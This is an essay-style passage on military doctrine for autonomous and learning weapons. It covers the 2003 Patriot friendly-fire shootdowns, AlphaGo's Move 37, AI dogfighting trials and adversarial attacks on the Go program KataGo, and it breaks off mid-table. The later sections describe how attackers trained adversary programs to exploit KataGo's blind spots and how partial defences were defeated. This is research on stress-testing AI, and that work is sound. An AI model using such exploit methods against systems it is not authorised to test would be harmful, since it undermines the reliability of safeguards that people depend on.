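# Military strategy for autonomous and learning weapons whose behaviour cannot be fully predicted

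## What doctrine assumes about a weapon, and how learning systems weaken the assumption

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles, shells and aircraft. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), cites a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute count of 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting, including 49 that meet this definition. Such autonomous weapons generally run on simple rules that engineers wrote.

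Newer designs use learning systems, meaning software that gets its behaviour from data or from trial and error. A learning system can do things for which nobody has managed to write good rules, such as recognising a half-hidden vehicle in a poor image, but nobody can fully predict what it will do. Military strategy for such weapons is about planning, commanding and deterring under that uncertainty.

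### What doctrine needs to know

Doctrine is the set of written principles by which a force plans to use its weapons and trains its people. It lets a pilot, a gunner and an infantry captain who have never met act on sound guesses about what the others will do. The military analyst Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power*, according to a Hoover Institution article, that doctrine and tactics matter far more to the outcome of modern battles than technological advantage does. If he is right, a weapon for which nobody can write doctrine is much less useful than its specifications suggest. States need doctrine too. Global Security Review's *Kissinger Was Right* recalls that Henry Kissinger, later US secretary of state, used "strategic doctrine" to mean the translation of power into policy, and warns that without such a doctrine the United States would have to act haphazardly.

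When a howitzer battery fires in support of advancing infantry, the planner needs to know three things. The first is what the weapon will do, which here means how far from the aim point a shell is likely to land. The second is what effects will follow, including how close the infantry can safely be and what happens to a building next to the target. The third is how quickly a commander can intervene. A call to cease fire stops the next round, but not the one already in the air. Safety distances, timings and the rules on who may order fire are all based on this knowledge.

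None of the three has to be exact. Shells scatter and some fail to explode, but gunners have tables for both. Doctrine can allow for error as long as planners know roughly how large it is and it can be corrected before the damage spreads.

### The problem as Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher posed it

*The Metamorphosis*, a 2019 Atlantic essay by Kissinger, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher, argues that AI undermines most of what strategists learned in the nuclear age. Deterrence, they reason, depends on rational parties who can see what the other side has, and arms control depends on disclosure. If AI develops weapons and tactics out of sight, in simulation, an adversary's ignorance of them becomes an advantage that a state would lose by disclosing them in negotiations. They ask, but don't answer, whether "weapons of unknowable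 potency" make war more or less likely, and whether fear of the unknown would tempt states to strike first.

The essay's main evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became the strongest player in the world in less than 24 hours. It made moves that experts found counterintuitive or simply wrong. This is good evidence that training can produce behaviour nobody expected, but weaker evidence about weapons, because a chess program has complete information and fixed rules, and the essay contains no military case.

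Traditional strategy assumed a human adversary whose conduct fits a recognisable framework, according to passages from *The Age of AI* (2021) that Gizmodo quotes in *AI Could be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*. The book says that an AI that pilots an aircraft or scans for targets follows a logic that may be "inscrutable to an adversary", does not respond to the usual signals and feints, and in most cases runs faster than human thought. Even the state that built the weapon "may not know exactly how powerful it is".

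The remark about the owner matters more for doctrine, because a force surprised by its own weapons cannot coordinate its units. The book's remedy is mostly to give people more time to decide. As Gardels describes it in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, rival powers would agree on ways to maximise decision time in a crisis and to prevent systems that outpace human decision-makers from taking irretrievable actions.

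### Has war not always been like this?

Sceptics reply that armies have long relied on soldiers who panic, allies who go home and animals that don't behave as intended. In the Second World War the Soviet army sent dogs carrying explosives against German tanks, and by the usual account some ran to Soviet tanks instead, because their handlers had trained them on those. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist, made uncertainty central to his account of war two centuries ago, and he still has defenders. *From the Editor* (2025), in the Journal of Advanced Military Studies, introduces an article in which Major Vincenzo Gallitelli upholds Clausewitz's conventions while criticising the rise of AI. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) raises a different objection, that futurists worry about how tomorrow's machines will behave in today's wars, when the political and organisational context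 of war may also be changing.

The sceptics are right that uncertainty is not new, but commanders' ways of coping with unpredictable people may not all carry over to machines. A commander can guess what a frightened or tired soldier will do, having been frightened and tired. Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that AI systems do not make decisions as people do, whereas human psychology would govern any use of nuclear weapons. Soldiers also make different mistakes, many of which cancel out, while copies of one program are liable to make the same mistake at the same time. People act slowly enough for others to interrupt them, and a soldier's character does not usually change overnight.

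The problem is new to the extent that a machine removes these supports. That varies greatly from weapon to weapon, so it helps to separate the ways it can happen.

### Perception, pace and learning

The perception gap opens when a system learns in training to respond to patterns that people do not see. A sensor that detects what humans cannot is not enough to create it. An anti-radar loitering weapon, a cross between a missile and a drone, circles until it picks up a radar emission, but engineers chose that signature and can write it down. By contrast, suppose developers train a seeker on thousands of pictures of tanks. It may respond to the hull, or to track marks and shadows that usually come with a hull. The crew sees a tank in the same image and assumes that the seeker has found it for the same reason. The ICRC says such systems have no understanding of meaning or context and therefore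 make mistakes that a human never would. The Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* says that AI is very good at finding things but that an opponent can fool it, and planners have to work with both facts.

Experience with self-driving cars suggests that long practice does not close this gap. US regulators require companies to report crashes in which some form of autonomy was engaged. *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) draws on an analysis of such reports from San Francisco, where most development and deployment has taken place. The analysis found four general kinds of crash, the first listed being missed detections.

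The pace gap arises when a system acts faster than people can judge. Some tanks carry an active protection system, which detects an incoming rocket and fires at it. A rocket-propelled grenade launched from 200 metres away arrives in about a second. No crew can assess the threat and approve a response in that time, so the last human decision is to switch the system on. Schmidt has warned more generally, as Patricia Jaworek of the Nuclear Threat Initiative reports, that "compression of time puts meaningful human control at risk."

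The learning gap arises when a system behaves in ways nobody wrote and its behaviour may change. In The Atlantic, Kissinger and his co-authors mention driverless cars that sometimes inch forward at a red light along with impatient human drivers, though nothing in the cars' driving rules suggests it. A military example would be a drone team that receives a new recognition model trained on last month's footage. The drone's airframe, controls and name stay the same. It no longer attacks burnt-out wrecks, as intended, but it also fails to recognise vehicles under one kind of netting, and nobody has noticed.

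A weapon can have one of these gaps without the others. An active protection system that runs on fixed rules can have only a pace gap. An image classifier that advises an analyst with an hour to spare has a perception gap but no pace gap, and the analyst may well catch its errors. If the same classifier is used in a weapon that strikes within seconds, nobody has time to catch them.

### Predictable, understandable and reliable

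Diplomats had argued for years about whether autonomous weapons are predictable and understandable without agreeing on what the words meant. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), was published to clarify the terms. It starts from the demand that AI should do what people expect, for reasons they can understand. It defines predictability as how far people can say in advance what a system will do in given conditions and what will follow, and understandability as how far they can grasp why the system did what it did.

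People can predict what a system will do without understanding how it works, as most do with a pocket calculator. But Article 36, a British group that works on weapons regulation, argues that users who don't understand a system well enough will also be less able to predict it, and for war this seems right. A long record of good performance supports predictions only for conditions like those in the record. To predict how the system will behave in other conditions, a person needs some idea of why it worked.

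Understandability also matters socially and legally. In the Modern War Institute's *Laplace's Demon and the Black Box of Artificial Intelligence*, a soldier predicts that his commander would punch him in the face if his only reason for a plan was that the computer had recommended it. The law of war requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians, and the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) opens with the question of whether a process counts as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome.

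The ICRC distinguishes between predictability in the narrow sense, which means knowing the process by which a system carries out its task, and in the broad sense, which means knowing the outcome. An anti-personnel landmine is highly predictable in the narrow sense because it explodes when anything over a certain weight presses on it, but the person who lays it does not know who will step on it, or when. Similarly, the user of a loitering weapon that attacks only a certain radar signature cannot say which radar it will hit, where, or who will be nearby. Weapons that do not learn can therefore act predictably and still have unpredictable effects, and learning adds uncertainty about the process.

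The ICRC uses "reliability" to mean how often a system fails. A commander also needs to know the circumstances in which it fails, and an average leaves those out. Suppose a seeker identifies 98 of 100 vehicles correctly in trials. If the two failures were random, a commander can treat them like dud shells and send two weapons against each important target, which cuts the chance of failure from 2 in 100 to 4 in 10,000 (0.02 × 0.02). Now suppose both failures involved vehicles under wet netting, and the seeker always fails on such vehicles. The average is still 98 per cent, but against a battalion hiding under wet nets every weapon will fail, and sending a second one doesn't help because it runs the same software.

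### Frozen models and in-service learning

The netting is a small example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained in and those it is used in. The Soviet dogs had the same problem. It is worse in war than in most settings because data from real combat are scarce and the enemy has every reason to create conditions the developers did not think of. Geopolitical Hub's *Black Box paradox* reports three main sources of unpredictability from Holland Michel's work: deficient training, unverified data, and operating environments that keep changing, such as a city under attack. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) also lists the quality, availability and biases of data among the causes of unpredictable outcomes.

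In UNIDIR's announcement of a later report, Holland Michel calls the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable", and describes them as known unknowns, meaning that a force can be sure failures will occur but not which ones. "Unforeseeable" is probably too strong for a fixed-rule weapon that guards a ship on the open sea. It fits learning systems in varied surroundings better. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that treaties and policies fail to distinguish conventional autonomous weapons from those with modern AI, which may misclassify targets under unfamiliar conditions.

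Learning systems also differ in when they stop learning. A frozen model finishes training before use and changes only when people replace it. Unless its designers built in some randomness, it always gives the same output for the same input, and a test result stays true of that version for as long as it is in service. Surprises come from new inputs. With in-service learning, the system continues to learn after a force fields the weapon, either on board or through retraining on field data, so the weapon changes as well as its inputs. Each change makes the earlier tests less useful, and if the learning happens on board, two weapons that were identical when they left the factory may come to behave differently. A force might still accept this because the enemy adapts, which can make a frozen model less effective over time.

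Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher conflate systems that keep learning in service with systems that learned their behaviour in training and no longer change. In The Atlantic they write of AI's version of truth that "it modifies itself as it acquires and analyzes data", and in their book they call AIs "dynamic and emergent". This describes learning in service. But AlphaZero, their best example, would still surprise chess masters if its developers never trained it again. Freezing a model removes the uncertainty that comes from change over time, but not the uncertainty that comes from nobody having written its behaviour. Freezing also doesn't help if the developers trained the model towards a score that left out some of its effects.

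### In the loop and on the loop

The usual response to these problems is to keep a person involved, either as a "human in the loop", who must approve each attack, or as a "human on the loop", who watches and can stop an attack. Both are meant to secure the third thing doctrine needs, the chance to intervene.

According to the ICRC, an operator on the loop can supervise a weapon only with continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to act, and a working means of intervention, such as a communication link. A perception gap reduces awareness because the operator may not see what the system is responding to. A pace gap leaves too little time to act, and jamming can cut the link. Even when all three conditions hold, people tend to trust the machine too much or to feel that responsibility has passed to it. Intervening can also be dangerous, since a pilot who takes over from an autopilot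 without knowing the state of the aircraft can crash it.

In-the-loop control is stricter, but its value depends on what the person can see. Someone who has only a marked box on a screen and a few seconds to approve it adds little judgement. Requiring approval also slows the weapon and makes it useless when the link fails, so a force under pressure will want to relax the requirement.

Existing autonomous weapons have been manageable mainly because people limit the area, time, targets and conditions in which they may act. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, points out that users of the older defensive systems know roughly where force will fall, stay close enough to notice changes and switch the system off, and deal with simple targets such as projectiles in the sky. With these limits, users need to understand much less about how a system will behave, but accidents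 still happen. The ICRC notes that air defence systems of this kind have shot down friendly aircraft before the operators supervising them could intervene.

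## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003: surprise without learning

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. An American pilot also attacked a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to his jet. Patriot's behaviour surprised the Army even though no part of the system learned, engineers had written its rules, and the Army had fielded it in 1984.

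A Patriot battery has a radar, a set of launchers and a control station where a small crew watches the screens. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense, Patriot's job in this war was to stop tactical ballistic missiles, which are short-range rockets, and it had no role in defending against aircraft. It could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

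### Three incidents in eleven days

Shortly before three in the morning of 23 March, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their screen that indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, and got no reply. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, and the missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

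On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired first, and his anti-radiation missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to the Central Command statement in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. He had apparently mistaken the battery for an Iraqi one. The Defense Science Board does not say how the battery classified the F-16. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claimed, without naming a source, that the crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the battery in automatic mode.

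By then allied aircrews were wary of Patriot. The historian Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in The National Interest's *Fact*, reported that more than a few had to manoeuvre hard and call for help to get a battery to break its lock on them. Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, listed Patriot missiles among his top concerns in his last e-mail home, according to UPI (2003).

On 2 April a Patriot missile killed White in his F/A-18 near Karbala. Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) gives the fullest account. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers in standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody brought a launcher to ready, which gave people a chance to check the target again. On 2 April electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters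 ordered launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, which meant that the first available launcher fired once it was ready. The interceptor turns on its own seeker near the end of its flight, and the seeker found White's jet.

According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the official investigators concluded that two batteries had misidentified the jet as an incoming missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures. But if Hawley's account is right, nobody misclassified the F/A-18, because the track on the screen did not belong to an aircraft.

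### From radar track to launch

The radar detects and tracks an object, and the computer then compares the object's flight profile with stored criteria for each kind of threat. The battery also sends IFF queries, and a missing reply counts towards a hostile classification. This rule is reasonable because enemy missiles do not reply, but it also counts against a friendly aircraft whose transponder has failed.

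The result appears on the crew's screen as a symbol. The crew are then supposed to consider information the computer lacks, such as friendly flight routes and reports from other units, and to check the rules of engagement. In semi-automatic mode the system does not fire until an operator authorises the shot, so a person is in the loop. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes Patriot an autonomous weapon with a person on the loop. An operator can also abort the interceptor in flight.

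Automatic mode therefore leaves the crew with the difficult task of noticing when the computer is wrong and stopping it in time. Hawley describes the mode as mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators can influence the process short of halting it.

The Tornado case suggests that the choice of mode matters less than one might expect. In the British account, the crew launched the missile themselves, but they had little to go on except the symbol and the missing IFF reply. The computer had already taken the missing reply into account, so the crew's approval added little.

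### What the investigators found

The British board of inquiry accepted that the crew had followed their rules of engagement, and looked for earlier causes. The Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider air picture. Nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The Tornado's encrypted IFF, Mode 4, also failed, most likely because of a power fault that gave no warning in the cockpit.

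US Central Command put more weight on the transponder. Its investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", as DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British reading is more useful for doctrine because broad criteria and permissive rules endanger every aircraft whose transponder breaks, not just one.

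The Defense Science Board examined all three incidents and found three shortfalls. Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and warships did not share data as people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, the operating protocol was largely automatic and the Army had trained operators to trust the software, an approach that would suit a heavy missile attack but not this war.

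John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied the incidents for the Army from 2004. The general who commissioned the work asked him how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very poor at watching a system that nearly always works. They are slow to notice when something goes wrong and even slower to take over. They also develop automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on the machine's recommendations.

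Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that operational tests had already shown the system misclassifying tracks, but that this information never reached training. Crews practised routines, and users still believed that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. The Army had also made the problem worse after the 1991 Gulf War by cutting training and putting less experienced people in the control stations.

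Hawley had warned of such trouble in a 1992 working paper, so he has a stake in this account. But the Army's board of inquiry also criticised training by rote drills, and the Defense Science Board independently asked for more operator control.

### Rare errors and 41,000 flights

Crews and commanders could trust Patriot because errors of this kind were rare. Suppose, for illustration, that the system misclassifies and engages one friendly sortie (one flight by one aircraft) in 20,000. The Defense Science Board counted some 41,000 coalition sorties in the 30 days of the war, so about two shootdowns would be expected. If errors on different sorties are independent, the chance of at least one shootdown is 1 − 0.99995^41,000, or about 87 per cent.

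The rate of one error in 20,000 friendly flights is hypothetical. It is based on the two losses in 41,000 sorties, so its match with the real toll is not evidence for it. But it shows that a system could handle 99.995 per cent of friendly flights correctly and still cause such losses. A trial with a few hundred flights would very probably find nothing wrong.

A crew looking at a missile symbol needs a different number, the chance that the symbol is right. Patriot engaged nine real ballistic missiles in the war. With nine correct alarms and two false ones, the symbol is right about 82 per cent of the time. This matches the actual record, in which two of the 11 engagements by US units, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft.

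If the enemy fired 400 missiles while friendly aircraft flew only 1,000 sorties, the same software with the same error rate would produce 0.05 expected false alarms, or one for every 8,000 real ones. In that war, crews should trust the symbol and fire at once, as the Army had taught them to do. In Iraq, however, friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missile engagements by more than 4,000 to one.

The errors are probably not independent. A dead transponder stays dead for the whole flight, and aircraft that descend along the same route present similar profiles to the same battery. If errors cluster in this way, the expected number of losses can remain at two while both a war with no losses and a night with several become more likely.

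### A mode designed for another war

One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that they had adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American anti-ballistic missile system of the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where there was little to confuse with a warhead. Commanders facing such an attack would have accepted great risks. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where objects are harder to identify.

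When the Army fielded Patriot, it told units not to use automatic mode, which was meant for nuclear war. In 1991, Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles left operators too little time to manage each engagement, so crews switched to automatic. Patriot appeared to succeed, although outside experts disputed how many Scuds it had stopped. Because of this apparent success, automatic mode became normal practice, even among friendly aircraft, without any single decision to adopt it.

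The result resembles distribution shift, except that Patriot had its designers' assumptions about air traffic instead of training data. In the ICRC's terms, the process was predictable but the outcome was not. An engineer could have said exactly which flight profiles met the criteria, but nobody had worked out that a Tornado returning to base with a failed transponder would meet them.

Hawley told his director that the shootdowns did not surprise him at all. He thought specialists could predict quite well what kinds of error automation would cause, but not when or how often they would occur. Doctrine writers could have used such predictions, for instance by telling crews which friendly aircraft were likely to look like missiles.

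### What changed, and at what price

Commanders could change firing permissions fastest because this needed no new software. They first kept launchers in standby, but a Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18 while that rule was in force. The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, then withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless the Air Force controller specifically authorised it. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for that, and Hawley judges that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war.

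The restriction did no harm only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. Patriot had already engaged nine, all heading for areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths. Batteries let another six go because of where they were going to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. If the restriction had applied from the first day, it would probably have saved two aircraft and three lives, but it might also have let most of the nine missiles through. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

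The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, described in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), also by Hawley. Operators must explicitly consent to each engagement, and the launchers need not go into standby. This is a better compromise than a ban, but it makes each engagement depend again on people and their limits. A crew that must approve every shot may not keep up with a mass attack, and Hawley still thinks a high level of automation is necessary in such an attack.

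Changes to identification reduce protection less. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check for every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board wanted Mode 4 repaired and safe corridors for returning aircraft. A working transponder does not weaken missile defence, but tighter criteria for identifying missiles and safe corridors can. If engineers fit the criteria to the missiles Iraq is known to have, the battery may not recognise a type that intelligence has missed. If a battery is slower to fire along a corridor, it has less time to stop an enemy missile on that path.

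Training changed the least. Instructors now teach crews that the system can be wrong, show them cases like those of 2003, and explain how to query a classification. But the Army did not lengthen the courses much, and it kept moving people to new posts before they became proficient. Hawley reports that similar errors still occurred in later tests, particularly when events departed from the script. More experience might not be enough. A study cited in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* found experienced pilots more prone than novices to omission errors, in which people fail to act because the automation has not alerted them. Scepticism is also risky, because a crew that doubts a real missile for too long will not stop it.

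### Were the failures human?

The shootdowns can be explained by human decisions and mistakes. Headquarters put a battery into action before its communications equipment arrived, an officer lost track of which mode his units were in, and crews believed what the Army had taught them. Georgetown University's CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* supports this explanation. It compares the Army's handling of Patriot with the Navy's handling of Aegis, its shipboard air defence system, and argues that organisations can use the same technology very differently. Doctrine, training and certification can create or limit automation bias.

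Good organisation does not remove the danger, as CSET acknowledges. In December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down one of the Navy's own Super Hornets over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026). Such mistakes do not require an automated launcher. A single Kuwaiti fighter pilot may have shot down the three American F-15s that Kuwaiti forces destroyed in March 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report that cites unnamed sources and is relayed in Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky*. Suspicion had earlier fallen on a Patriot battery.

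The objection is largely right about 2003, but it treats software and organisation as rival explanations when each made the other dangerous. The crews' trust in the system would have done no harm if the criteria had excluded a descending Tornado, and even loose criteria would have done much less harm if the crew had been used to doubting them and could see the wider air picture.

The objection is not reassuring about weapons that learn. The Army had written criteria, nearly twenty years of experience, test results that showed the fault and a warning from one of its researchers, yet it did not adjust in time. Afterwards, the British board could at least read the criteria and recommend tighter ones. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) argues that the same kind of misclassification can now be embedded in training data and model weights, where there may be no single rule to find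 or correct.

Learning could also help, since a classifier trained on the radar tracks of many aircraft and missiles might separate a Tornado from an anti-radiation missile better than broad written criteria did. But a lower error rate would mean longer stretches without a false alarm, and Hawley found that long periods of success make crews complacent. The remaining errors might also be harder to teach crews about, because instructors could not derive them from a written rule. A force that replaces fixed rules with learned ones should therefore expect to need better-trained crews and, at least at first, stricter firing permissions, even if the new system makes fewer mistakes.

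## Go programs and AI fighter pilots: surprising skill and hidden weakness

People don't write rules like Patriot's for a program that teaches itself. Programs that play the board game Go are useful for studying the consequences, because they are far stronger than any person and anyone can replay their games. They have won with moves that experts took for mistakes, but they have also made mistakes that a beginner would avoid. Developers are now using related methods to train software to fly fighter aircraft.

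### How a program teaches itself

Two Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid. They capture stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A typical position offers about 250 possible moves, and a game lasts about 150 moves. In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, the philosopher Thomas Simpson calculates that this gives some 10^360 possible lines of play. No computer can check them all, so a program has to estimate.

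KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learns by playing against itself. For any position, its neural network gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The program uses both to search ahead, trying promising moves, simulating the replies and estimating the chance of winning in the resulting positions. It then plays a move, and a copy of the same program answers. Training afterwards shifts the network's move probabilities towards the moves that came out best in the search, and its estimates of winning towards the actual result. The slightly better network plays the next games.

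If the search tries a move to which the network gave almost no probability, and finds that it leads to good positions, training raises the move's probability. The program then tries it more often in later games, and if it keeps winning, the move becomes part of the program's normal play, whatever human players think of it. In an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, describes self-play as millions of such small discoveries stacked on one another. AlphaGo Zero, a version that learned without human games, rediscovered the corner openings that people had refined over thousands of years. It later replaced some of them with its own, which professionals now study.

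The training run took about 40 days and 29 million games (Feldman, Dant and Massey, *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, 2019). At 150 moves a game, that is about 4 billion positions. Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions (cited in Wang, Gleave and colleagues, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022), so the program has seen almost none of them. Its play in the rest depends on how well it generalises from the positions that it and its copies tend to reach.

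### Move 37 and the commander's dilemma

In 2016 AlphaGo won four games of a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it played a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge. Go players learn from a young age to make this kind of move only on the third or fourth line. Silver recalls that some people thought the operator had made an error. Fan Hui, a match judge and former opponent of AlphaGo, said that people never play such a move because it is bad. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human choosing it at 1 in 10,000.

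The move turned out to connect stones that AlphaGo had played earlier, and commentators later credited it with winning the game. Simpson thinks AlphaGo's objective helps to explain such moves. Its training rewarded winning by any margin equally, so it would choose a 90 per cent chance of a narrow win over an 89 per cent chance of a crushing one. Human players treat a large lead as a sign that they are winning. That sign is usually reliable, but AlphaGo could ignore it when it was misleading.

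Simpson calls this property "unpredictable brilliance". The action works, but experts would not have chosen it and might have refused it if a machine had recommended it. He expects the same from software that advises military headquarters. It might recommend sending a tank into a town, although commanders normally send infantry on foot because tanks are vulnerable in streets. The software may have calculated that no enemy infantry are nearby and that the tank can reach a bridge before the enemy finishes digging in, but the commander cannot see this calculation. She can defend rejecting the recommendation by accepted military standards, but may give up a decisive advantage. Following it risks the mission and her soldiers' lives.

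Rehearsals with the system help, but only up to a point. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations in exercises. Experts would have approved 960, all of them sound. Of the 40 they would have rejected, 20 are brilliant and 20 are blunders. The software is right 98 per cent of the time overall, but only half the time when it surprises the commander. She needs the second figure, which is based on only 40 cases. Simpson adds that exercises do not test the system against the actual enemy, who adapts.

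AlphaGo's Move 37 shows that a move can be good even when experts disapprove of it. It is not evidence of how often surprising moves are good, because people remember it for having worked. Finding out whether it was good was also easy and low-risk, because the organisers had agreed to play whatever AlphaGo chose and a bad move would have lost only a game.

### From the board to the cockpit

In August 2020 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ended its AlphaDogfight trials with five simulated gun fights between a program and an experienced F-16 pilot. The program won all five. If the two had been evenly matched, the program would have had about a 1 in 32 chance of doing this, so the result is fair evidence that it was better than this pilot at this task.

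Simpson, drawing on the defence analyst Paul Scharre, writes that the program strongly preferred to shoot while the two aircraft were flying straight at each other. Human pilots try to get behind their opponent. A head-on shot gives them a fraction of a second to aim while they are mostly trying to avoid a collision, and training rules forbid it.

Move 37 is a clearer example of a program discovering something people had missed. Pilots already knew about the head-on shot and had good reasons to avoid it, some of which were missing from the simulation, where a collision killed nobody. The program also received exact data on its opponent's position, which a real aircraft has to estimate with its sensors. In a war, a force might accept the risk of collision for an uncrewed aircraft, but the crews of aircraft flying beside it would need to know that it fights this way.

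DARPA and the US Air Force then tested AI in the air with the X-62A, a modified F-16. In April 2024 they announced that it had flown mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 in 2023, coming within 2,000 feet of it. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off but did not need to during the dogfights. Officials did not say who won. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, so the flights did not all test the same version.

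In 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing announced that an AI agent had flown a Gripen E fighter with a safety pilot on board. The agent manoeuvred for an engagement beyond visual range and signalled to the pilot when to fire. In one of the flights, the opponent was another Gripen.

Unlike the 2020 contest, these flights tested the software in the air, with real sensors and aircraft dynamics. But they were still exercises with agreed limits, so they are weak evidence of how such software would fare against an enemy who had studied it and was looking for situations it handles badly. Researchers have tested Go programs against opponents of this kind.

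### The attacks on KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo, not to be a better Go player overall. They could show a copy of KataGo any position and read its outputs, but they could not inspect the numbers inside its network. The adversary played repeatedly against a frozen KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

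The first adversary led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo did not search ahead. The researchers then added a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program. When they trained an adversary against this repaired version, they found a more serious weakness.

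The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. A human player would see the threat and save the stones. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture.

Searching for longer helps KataGo less than one might expect. Researchers measure search in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. At 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but it lost 97 per cent of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which would take more than an hour per move on high-end home computers, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

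Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that he had wrestled with whether programs like KataGo should still be called superhuman. KataGo was strong against ordinary opponents, but that did not predict how it would do against an opponent trained to beat it.

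People can exploit the weakness too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90 per cent of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo program. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose.

### How far the defences held

In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08 per cent of the program's self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. Later versions beat the original adversary almost every time. But after the researchers trained the adversary further against one of these versions, the adversary won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

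Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in more depth in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They attacked newer versions of KataGo that had trained for longer on such positions. They also ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo trained against it. They then replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer. The first three rows of the table show results from Wang and colleagues, and the rest show results from Tseng and colleagues.

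| Program attacked | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
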